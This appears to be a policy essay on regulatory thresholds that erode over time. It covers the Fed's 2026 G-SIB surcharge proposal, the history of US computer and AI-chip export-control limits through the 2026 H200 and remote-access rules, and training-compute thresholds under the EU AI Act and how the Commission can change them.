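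The review completed in July 2018 added the trading-volume indicator and included banks' insurance subsidiaries in several other indicators. The Committee kept the five equal categories, the cutoff, the buckets and the cap. According to JD Supra, the Committee concluded that the framework was meeting its main objective and needed no fundamental change. The revised scores applied from 2021, and the resulting surcharges took effect in January 2023, four and a half years after the decision. The Committee promised another review by 2021, in which it would look for a way to remove the cap.

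Instead, the Basel Committee abolished the three-year review cycle. In its consultation on the change, the Committee (2021) explained that the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it wanted to mark a clear end to the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Under the new text, quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021), the Committee regularly monitors and reviews the method, with no fixed date.

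IIF and ISDA (2021), two international finance industry groups, warned that replacing the review cycle could create more uncertainty, even if it meant fewer reviews. With scheduled reviews, banks know when the rules might change and have an occasion to argue for changes.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on window-dressing, in which banks shrink some activities just before the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. It suggested using averages over the year instead. It may also raise the size at which banks must publish their indicators, now €200 billion in exposures. An increase to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from publishing them, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026). So even a system built on relative scores contains a fixed sum that needs updating. The cap that the Committee hoped to remove by 2021 also remains in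 place.

### The Fed's 2026 proposal

When the Fed adopted method 2, it recognized that growth could raise scores without any increase in risk, and said it would re-evaluate the framework periodically, but set no date. Its 2023 proposal would have averaged the indicators over the year and made surcharges rise in smaller steps, but would have left the coefficients unchanged. In March 2026 the Fed withdrew that proposal and published a new one that keeps both changes and also updates the coefficients.

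Under the new proposal, the Fed would first divide the coefficients for the four unchanged categories by 1.2. This would lower them by about 17 percent, though the Fed sometimes describes it as a 20 percent reduction. The Fed would then adjust all the coefficients every year for nominal GDP, using a three-year average to smooth sudden changes. For example, the adjustment calculated in 2028 would compare average GDP in 2025–2027 with average GDP in 2024–2026. If GDP grew by 5 percent a year, the coefficients would fall by just under 5 percent a year.

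The Fed would not raise the coefficients if the three-year average of American nominal GDP fell, because higher surcharges could discourage lending in a slump. This protection would rarely matter, since that average last fell in the 1930s.

The proposal would also change how the Fed measures short-term funding. Under the current formula, a bank can lower its score by acquiring more risk-weighted assets, without reducing its short-term funding. The Fed would instead multiply the dollar amount of that funding by a coefficient, set so that short-term funding makes up 20 percent of the eight banks' combined score. That was the share intended in 2015, but the actual share has been about 30 percent.

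This part of the proposal has divided the banks. Those with relatively small risk-weighted assets would gain from it, and those with large ones would lose. Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns.

Smaller steps would deal with another weakness of the buckets. A bank can now go from 330 to 429 points without any increase in its surcharge, but one more point costs it half a percentage point. The Federal Reserve has observed that method 2 scores tend to cluster just below these boundaries, especially at the end of the year. Under the proposal, the surcharge would rise by 0.1 points for every 20 points of score. (One example in the proposal pairs a score of 280 with a surcharge of 2.5 percent. The correct surcharge for 280 is 1.5 percent, and the Fed evidently meant 480.)

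Averaging the indicators and correcting their definitions would raise method 2 scores by 3 to 4 percent, but the Fed estimates that scores would fall by 29 percent on average, with the new coefficients and the new funding measure contributing about equally to the decline. The average surcharge would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and the total capital that surcharges require would fall by $23 billion, or 10 percent.

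The rule was close to completion at the start of December 2026. According to EconoTimes, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize it shortly, but she gave no date. She expected a vote on the related Basel capital rules by the end of the year. Schroeder (2026) reported the testimony for Reuters in *Bowman*.

### How much past growth to remove

The large banks want the Fed to go further. A comment letter from the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), which represent them, called the 2015 rule flawed because the Fed had not adjusted its coefficients for economic growth in more than a decade. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* puts nominal growth since the end of 2012 at 91 percent and recommends adjusting for all of it by dividing the coefficients by 1.91, which would cut them almost in half.

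The table compares this with the Fed's proposal and the three alternatives it considered. All of the Fed's options include the new funding measure.

| Option | Coefficients divided by | Average surcharge | Change in total surcharge capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 1 | 2.7% | None |
| Recalculate from the latest global totals | Varies by indicator | 2.4% | −2.4% |
| Fed's proposal | 1.2 | 2.3% | −10% |
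| Consumer prices since 2015 | 1.34 | 2.1% | −18% |
| Growth of a "reference bank" | 1.4 | 2.0% | −22% |
| Banks' proposal: GDP since 2012 | 1.91 | 1.7% | No estimate |

The average surcharge weights each bank equally, while the last column depends mostly on the largest banks. Recalculating from global totals would lower the average noticeably but reduce total capital very little, so most of the benefit would go to the smaller G-SIBs.

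The gap between 1.2 and 1.91 comes more from the choice of benchmark than from the starting year. The Fed arrived at 1.2 by comparing the growth of method 2 scores with the growth of method 1 scores since 2019. Starting in 2014 would have given about the same result, because the two methods moved together until 2019. The Fed's correction for past years therefore compares American banks with banks worldwide, while the Forum's compares them with the American economy.

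For future years, however, the Fed would index the coefficients to GDP, so it has not settled on a single benchmark for the scores. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a critical analysis published by Risk.net, calculates that GDP indexing since 2015 would have cut the coefficients by 39.4 percent by 2025, more than double the one-time reduction the Fed proposes. It also points out that recalculating from the latest global totals would reduce surcharge capital by only 2.4 percent. The Fed prefers GDP because it is simpler and lets banks predict their scores without knowing what foreign competitors will do.

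The banks have a good case that growth alone has raised their recent scores. Method 2 scores rose by 18 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024. Even if the funding part, about 30 percent of the total, did not grow at all, the other four categories together rose by only about a quarter, while nominal GDP grew by roughly 36 percent. By those four categories, the American G-SIBs therefore became smaller relative to the economy while their scores went up.

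That supports indexing, but it does not show that the 2015 surcharges were the right ones to return to. The Forum also notes that the average surcharge would still exceed the 1.4 percent that method 1 requires. But the Basel standard is a minimum, and the Fed chose to go above it.

### Whether absolute size matters

The Fed justifies indexing by calling systemic risk "inherently a relative concept". If the economy doubles, so do tax revenues and the capital of other banks, which makes a failure of a given dollar size easier to absorb. Opponents of lower surcharges reply that a bank's absolute size still matters.

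One reason is that a failing bank may have to sell assets quickly, pushing down prices and causing losses elsewhere. The damage depends on how much it sells and how much buyers can take then, and buyers' capacity does not necessarily grow with GDP. In its proposal, the Fed makes a similar argument for replacing the funding ratio with a dollar amount, which it says would more directly measure the possible damage from forced sales. It would then index that amount to GDP like everything else.

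Another reason is that very large banks are difficult to sell. When First Republic failed in 2023 with about $230 billion in assets, regulators sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. A G-SIB with several trillion dollars in assets would have far fewer possible buyers, and a merger of two such banks would create an even larger one. Economic growth does not obviously make such banks easier to sell.

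These arguments are more relevant to how high the surcharge should be than to whether it should be indexed. With fixed coefficients, surcharges rise with inflation, which has nothing to do with forced sales or the number of buyers. If regulators think giant banks need more capital, they can require it directly.

GDP indexing also partly avoids the Basel method's failure to register growth across the whole industry. Suppose all banks grow by 8 percent a year for five years while the economy grows by 4 percent. Their Basel scores stay the same, but scores indexed to GDP rise by about 21 percent (ignoring the delay from averaging). Banks would then need more capital as the industry outgrew the economy. One commenter on the Fed's proposal would accept GDP indexing only with a limit of 2 percent a year. In the earlier example of a bank growing at 5 percent, that limit would slow the score's drift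 but still let it rise from 400 to about 500 in ten years.

A stronger objection to the one-time cut starts from how the surcharges were originally set. The Fed compared each G-SIB with a reference bank, a large bank just outside the group. A G-SIB whose failure would do four times as much damage should hold enough capital to be a quarter as likely to fail, so that the expected damage is the same. One of the Fed's alternatives would divide the coefficients by 1.4, which is mathematically the same as assuming that the reference bank's score is 40 percent higher. The damage from a G-SIB's failure would then look smaller by comparison, so the G-SIBs would need less capital.

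The government treated the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as a systemic risk even though the bank was not a G-SIB, which is a reason to be wary of that assumption. If banks outside the group can do that much harm, the reference bank was a poor standard for acceptable risk. A safer reference bank would be smaller, which would make the surcharges higher. The Fed could still index the coefficients to GDP from now on, but the case for lowering them first would be weaker.

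## Computer export controls: a performance threshold raised again and again

Economic growth erodes a dollar threshold for banks by about 5 percent a year. Computers improve much faster, so a limit on their speed can be out of date within months. The United States has nevertheless used such limits for decades to decide which computers, and more recently which AI chips, need a license for export to countries such as China and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven changes to the computer limit between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold.

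These limits apply to speed, in operations per second, whereas the training-compute thresholds in AI laws apply to a total.

### Two ways to rate a computer

Governments control exports of powerful computers because the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Until 2006, American officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from the machine's design rather than measured in a test.

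1. Take the largest number of operations that each processor could perform in a second.
2. Adjust for the length of the numbers it works on, by multiplying by 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96). An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counts as two-thirds.
3. Add up the processors. If they share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts at 75 percent.

A server with 32 processors of 7,800 MTOPS each would therefore have a rating of

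7,800 × (1 + 31 × 0.75) ≈ 189,000 MTOPS

In 2006 President George W. Bush replaced this formula with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point. Only calculations with at least 64-bit precision count. The exporter multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed 0.83 trillion calculations per second on vector processors and 2.5 trillion on others.

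The table lists the main limits. Until 1995, they are the general definition of a supercomputer. From then on, they are the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1994 | 195 MTOPS | Cold War definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The Cold War had ended and ordinary workstations were getting faster |
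| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A forecast that governments could not control 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Officials considered machines at the old levels "widely available" |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Faster machines on the market |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Faster machines on the market |
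| January 2001 | 85,000 | Faster servers, and the ease of linking small computers together |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A forecast that 32-processor servers would soon be common |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | MTOPS had become outdated |

Between July 1999 and January 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every eight months. That was faster than individual processors improved, but manufacturers were also putting more of them in each server, and a server's rating included all its processors.

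The 2006 change of metric also raised the limit substantially. The 32-processor servers on which the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based could perform roughly 0.13 trillion high-precision calculations per second, or about 0.04 weighted teraflops. For that design, the new limit was almost twenty times the old one. Later revisions raised it to 70 weighted teraflops.

Some increase in the limit was unavoidable. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put the performance of most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1995 limits, a company would have needed a license to sell many of them to an ordinary Chinese business. The dispute was over how far to raise the limit and what evidence to use.

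### What buyers can get and what militaries need

In 1993 President Clinton decided to reassess the computer export controls periodically, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Seymour Goodman, a specialist in computing and international security, led two Stanford University studies for the government, in 1995 and 1998. In *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), he had already examined whether governments could control high-performance computers. One of his coauthors on that paper headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

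*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) names three conditions for effective controls. Some important security problems must require powerful computers. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. And the computers must be possible to control, for example because they are large, expensive and few in number.

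The method turns these conditions into two bounds.

1. Find the fastest computer that a country of concern could get whatever the United States did, either from foreign makers or because American models were too common to police. This is the lower bound. A limit below it burdens exporters without stopping anyone.
2. List the important military uses and the least computing power that each needs. These needs set the upper bound, because a limit above them lets the buyer do the work.
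3. Choose a limit between the two. As the lower bound rises, it overtakes the less demanding uses first. Once it has passed the most demanding one, no limit works.

GAO's 1998 review cites the 1995 study by Goodman and his colleagues, who thought that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Many American military programs used machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, so the gap between the machines that could not be controlled and those these programs used could close within about two years. Other programs needed 10,000 MTOPS or more.

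In 1995, then, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS could have kept both kinds of work out of reach. By 1997 a limit had to be at least 7,000 and could keep only work that needed 10,000 or more out of reach. If the lower bound kept rising at the same rate, about a quarter each year, it would reach 10,000 by around 1999. After that, a limit could keep only the most demanding uses out of reach.

Clinton set the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS, which the study expected to be the lowest performance level the government could control in 1997. This avoided a revision, but for a year or more it freed some machines that the government could still have controlled. By the study's reasoning, the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was too low, because it was well below the level the government could control. It also depended on exporters being able to tell which buyers were military.

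Neither bound was easy to measure. In *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report, GAO accepted that the Stanford work was a key element in the 1995 decision but criticized that work for offering little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO added in related testimony that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia. As far as GAO could tell, those countries could not freely buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else.

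GAO's other criticism was that the study had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with the computers. The computing power a military needs depends on what else it has, so a single upper bound for every buyer was too simple. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules. A powerful computer cannot reliably simulate a nuclear explosion without data and software from real tests, but a country with that data can use the computer to reduce or even eliminate further testing. China had the data, and the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* concluded that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work and that workstations it had recently bought from the United States greatly increased its computing power.

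### The waiting period Congress imposed

The 1995 policy left it to companies to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. In 1997 it came out that American computers had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to Chinese sites with possible military links. Congress responded that November in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998.

Under the act, an exporter had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the group that included China and Russia. Government agencies then had ten days to object, and an objection meant that the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

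- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
- all the militarily significant uses of such computers;
- the effect of those uses on American national security.

Few notifications led to a license requirement. According to GAO, the United States approved the export of 4,092 such computers to these countries from November 1997 to August 1999, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a license.

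The waiting period delayed increases but did not make them less frequent. Five of the seven increases that GAO counted came after the act, in a span of two and a half years. When the February 2000 increase took full effect that summer, Clinton was about to announce another. Congress did not block any of the increases, and late in 2000 it shortened the wait to 60 days.

A long wait also gave officials a reason to rely on forecasts of what companies would soon be selling. If a new threshold could take effect only six months later, one that matched the current market would be too low by then. Most of the people able to make such forecasts worked for the companies.

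Raising the limit also weakened monitoring. By 2004, exporters had to file reports after shipping licensed computers to these countries only if the machines exceeded 190,000 MTOPS, according to guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). GAO had warned in 2002 that the government could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers exported to countries such as China.

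### What computer makers asked for

Computer makers argued that controls on widely sold machines only shifted business to foreign competitors. Some wanted the MTOPS limit raised regularly, and others wanted it abolished. They also had allies in Congress. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's rules on licensing, notification and checks after shipment.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter in August 2001 from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. They described China as the important long-term market and said foreign competitors would capture it unless the limit rose.

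Commerce could have checked this with a formal study of foreign supply, but its officials told GAO that they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. The president's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of the new servers. GAO contacted all ten, five of them foreign, and found that by May 2002 only the American company Unisys was producing such a machine. Some companies planned to start in 2003 or later, and others had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for servers that powerful.

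The case for acting in January 2002 was that foreign competitors were about to sell computers of that speed. They were not, though the forecast may have been only premature, since such computers did later become common.

### A legal duty to explain, often unmet

The 2002 report was the latest in a series of poor justifications. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's report on the July 1999 increase implied more foreign supply than the government's own study supported. American companies and their partners overwhelmingly dominated the market for most such machines. In testimony in 2000, GAO said it could not assess the increase because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

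GAO criticized the president's reports on the two increases in 2000 for discussing individual computers but ignoring clusters, in which many smaller machines work together. Other countries could already assemble clusters that exceeded the new limits, so the omitted evidence favored the industry.

The Defense and State Departments disagreed about clusters. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clusters made it impossible to control powerful computers effectively, whatever the faults of the president's report. Both departments could be right about different tasks. Some calculations split easily into separate parts, while others require the processors to exchange results constantly, and a cluster does those less well. The president's report should have covered this difference,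 because it determines which military uses a limit on single machines can still prevent.

The United States also raised its limit without its allies' agreement. Countries normally coordinate such changes through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that then had 33 members. State Department officials thought that acting alone could make consensus on other controls harder to reach.

GAO repeatedly asked the executive branch to complete the analysis required by law. In 2002 it suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change. When the president adopted the new metric, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) again found the required analysis incomplete. The duty to explain an increase had little force because the increase could take effect even if the report was inadequate.

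These reports relied mainly on evidence of availability, so officials mostly argued from Goodman's lower bound. They could use that bound to judge when a limit had become useless, but not what they would lose by giving it up or how much higher a useful limit could be.

### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

Adjusted peak performance counts only calculations with at least 64-bit precision. AI developers mostly train models with shorter numbers, often of 16 bits or fewer, so the metric excludes most of an AI chip's computing power. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced separate limits for chips. In a later rule, BIS listed the military and intelligence uses of AI that concerned it, including electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance.

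The 2022 rule set two limits and required a license only for chips that reached both. The first limit was 4,800 for the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips. This rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

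Nvidia's A100 chip performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which had the same computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and needed no license. The Republic of Agora (2025) lists continued sales of slightly weaker chips as one reason the controls fell short of their goals.

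In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for data links and named the remaining measure total processing performance (TPP). A chip now needed a license if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop companies from evading the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. For somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 (or lower for dense designs), BIS created a lighter procedure that could let exporters ship after notifying the government.

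| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No license | No license |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | License | License |

The 2023 change closed one gap, so Nvidia's redesign turned to a feature that the new rule did not limit, memory speed. The resulting chip, the H20, had a TPP of just under 2,400 and a density of only about 2.9, but its memory was very fast. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company is running a finished model for its users.

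A limit can still have an effect when a company redesigns its chips to comply. The H20 had less than half the A800's computing speed, so the 2023 rule did reduce the performance available to Chinese buyers. But in each redesign, Nvidia gave up as little as possible on the features that BIS measured and kept or improved the others.

### Allowing stronger chips to China

In April 2025 the government used its designation power to tell Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published limits. By July the government had reversed course and said it would grant licenses. On December 8 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

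The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a license. BIS previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

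BIS seems to have chosen these numbers to fit the two products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the MI325X's TPP as 20,800, 1 percent below the new ceiling. The H200 is further below the ceiling, but its TPP is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a license and almost seven times the H20's.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Computer makers used the same argument around 2000. On Goodman's method, this argument justifies a higher limit only if Chinese buyers can already get equivalent chips or if the extra performance has no important military use. BIS offers evidence for neither in its explanation of the rule. The rule took effect the day BIS published it, because the 2018 export-control law exempts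 such rules from the usual requirements to wait and invite comments.

BIS designed the attached conditions more carefully than the ceiling. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The cap on shipments matters most, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which a limit on each chip's speed does not prevent.

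These safeguards depend on careful review. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached China. Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in late October, but Nvidia stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. By late 2026, China was therefore limiting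 H200 sales more tightly than the United States was.

### The rule in force in December 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls from chips to data centers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, with public comments to follow. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

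Together with the earlier rules, it produces these main thresholds:

| Transaction | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a chip to China | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | The exporter needs a license |
| Selling a chip above those limits to China | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets the conditions; otherwise it presumes denial |
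| Supplying chips to a data center that serves Chinese companies remotely | More than 12,000,000 TPP in total for those companies | The supplier needs a license, which BIS considers case by case |

The same rules cover Macau. The license requirement and the data-center threshold also apply to other countries under an American arms embargo, but the case-by-case review does not, so BIS still presumes it will deny applications to sell them chips above the 2023 limits. Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting other officials. BIS also formally repealed a January 2025 worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced,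 including its control on the trained parameters of AI models.

The data-center threshold adds up the TPP of all the chips, so about 760 H200s or 2,400 A800s would exceed it. This addresses a weakness GAO pointed out in 2000, that a country could link computers that were each below the limit. BIS also counts separate data centers as one if they are linked to share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers, and lists the threshold and the way chips are added up as key subjects for comments. Operators may therefore adapt to the new number as chip designers did to the old ones. BIS exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, so the rule's effect also depends on how well BIS can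 tell what a customer is running.

In Goodman's terms, renting and smuggling chips both raise the lower bound, because they increase what a buyer can get despite the controls. The new rule is meant to lower that bound again. Officials in the 1990s mostly treated the bound as something to forecast, but enforcement can change it. If BIS can keep rented and smuggled chips scarce, a lower limit on direct sales becomes more useful and the case for the 21,000 ceiling weakens.

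Congress may soon impose a limit of its own. In July the Senate's annual defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the final version of the bill, though it was not yet law. The act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The power to block licenses would be a more direct check than the 1998 act, which made the president explain and wait before raising the limit, but it would apply to individual licenses rather than the limit itself.

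## Training-compute thresholds in AI law and who may change them

The main laws on advanced AI models set their thresholds in training compute rather than chip speed. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York use 10²⁶. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the EU threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California and New York wrote theirs into statute, so only their legislatures can change them.

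### How developers count operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate a model's total training compute.

1. Start from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach.
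2. Start from the model. For many language models, multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and reaches 40 percent of it:

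20,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵

If the company is training a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, the second method gives the same answer:

6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is about four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The same chips would pass the EU threshold after about 15 days of training and the American one after about 146 days.

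In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that the two methods of estimating training compute usually agree, and that their results differ by no more than a factor of two even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs. The Commission accepts a developer's own estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore be slightly above 10²⁵.

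Deciding which operations to include is harder. The Commission's general rule is to count every operation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the operations another model uses to write private training data, even for drafts the developer discards. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models do not count.

Another exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer does not have to count the operations used to train the large model, so a distilled model can stay below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

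The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, while the export rules give more weight to operations on longer numbers. Many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers can double its count on the same hardware without getting a model twice as good.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

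The EU AI Act places a model in its stricter class if the model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Because this threshold is fixed and the definition is relative, a model can exceed the threshold without matching the most advanced models as those improve.

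A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. They should also keep counting after release, because any further training by the same company adds to the total.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer must supply evidence, such as test results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. The Commission will not exempt a model because its developer has made it safer, since the stricter duties already require developers to reduce the risk. Those duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument. The developer must then notify the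 Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In judging these arguments, the Commission treats "most advanced" as a level of capability that changes over time, and it considers how far the model exceeds 10²⁵. The developer of a mediocre model at 1.3 × 10²⁵ could therefore get an exemption today that it would not have got in 2023. This reduces the harm from an outdated number, but each exemption requires a notification, evidence and a reasoned decision, and the Commission would have to repeat the work for every ordinary model above the threshold. A developer whose model was among the leaders at the time of notification also has no express right to a new assessment after the model falls behind.

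The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same rules as models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The annex also sets its own threshold by presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

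Designation could make up for a compute threshold that is too high, but only if the Commission is ready to designate models. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February 2026 gave low priority to further rules on the designation criteria.

### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Despite the word "shall", the Commission decides when a change is necessary and has no deadline. The article does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the Commission said that it could change the number or add further thresholds.

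The European Commission makes the amendment through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure.

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member country has chosen.
2. It adopts the amendment and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months.
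4. If neither objects, the amendment takes effect. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's amendment by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so two or three governments cannot stop a change alone. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though earlier amendments would stay in force. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body objects.

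The Commission has a quicker way to change which models are covered. It can revise its guidelines on how to count operations without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. For example, if it decided that the count for a distilled model should include the training of the larger model it learned from, many small models could exceed 10²⁵ operations without any change to the threshold in the Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagreed would probably have to challenge the Commission in court.

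The Commission can easily change a threshold in its guidelines, and it has already done so. The Act does not specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose, though its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission converted that parameter count into training compute. It proposed 10²² FLOP in the spring of 2025 and settled on 10²³ in July, a tenfold increase that Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists among the main changes from the draft.

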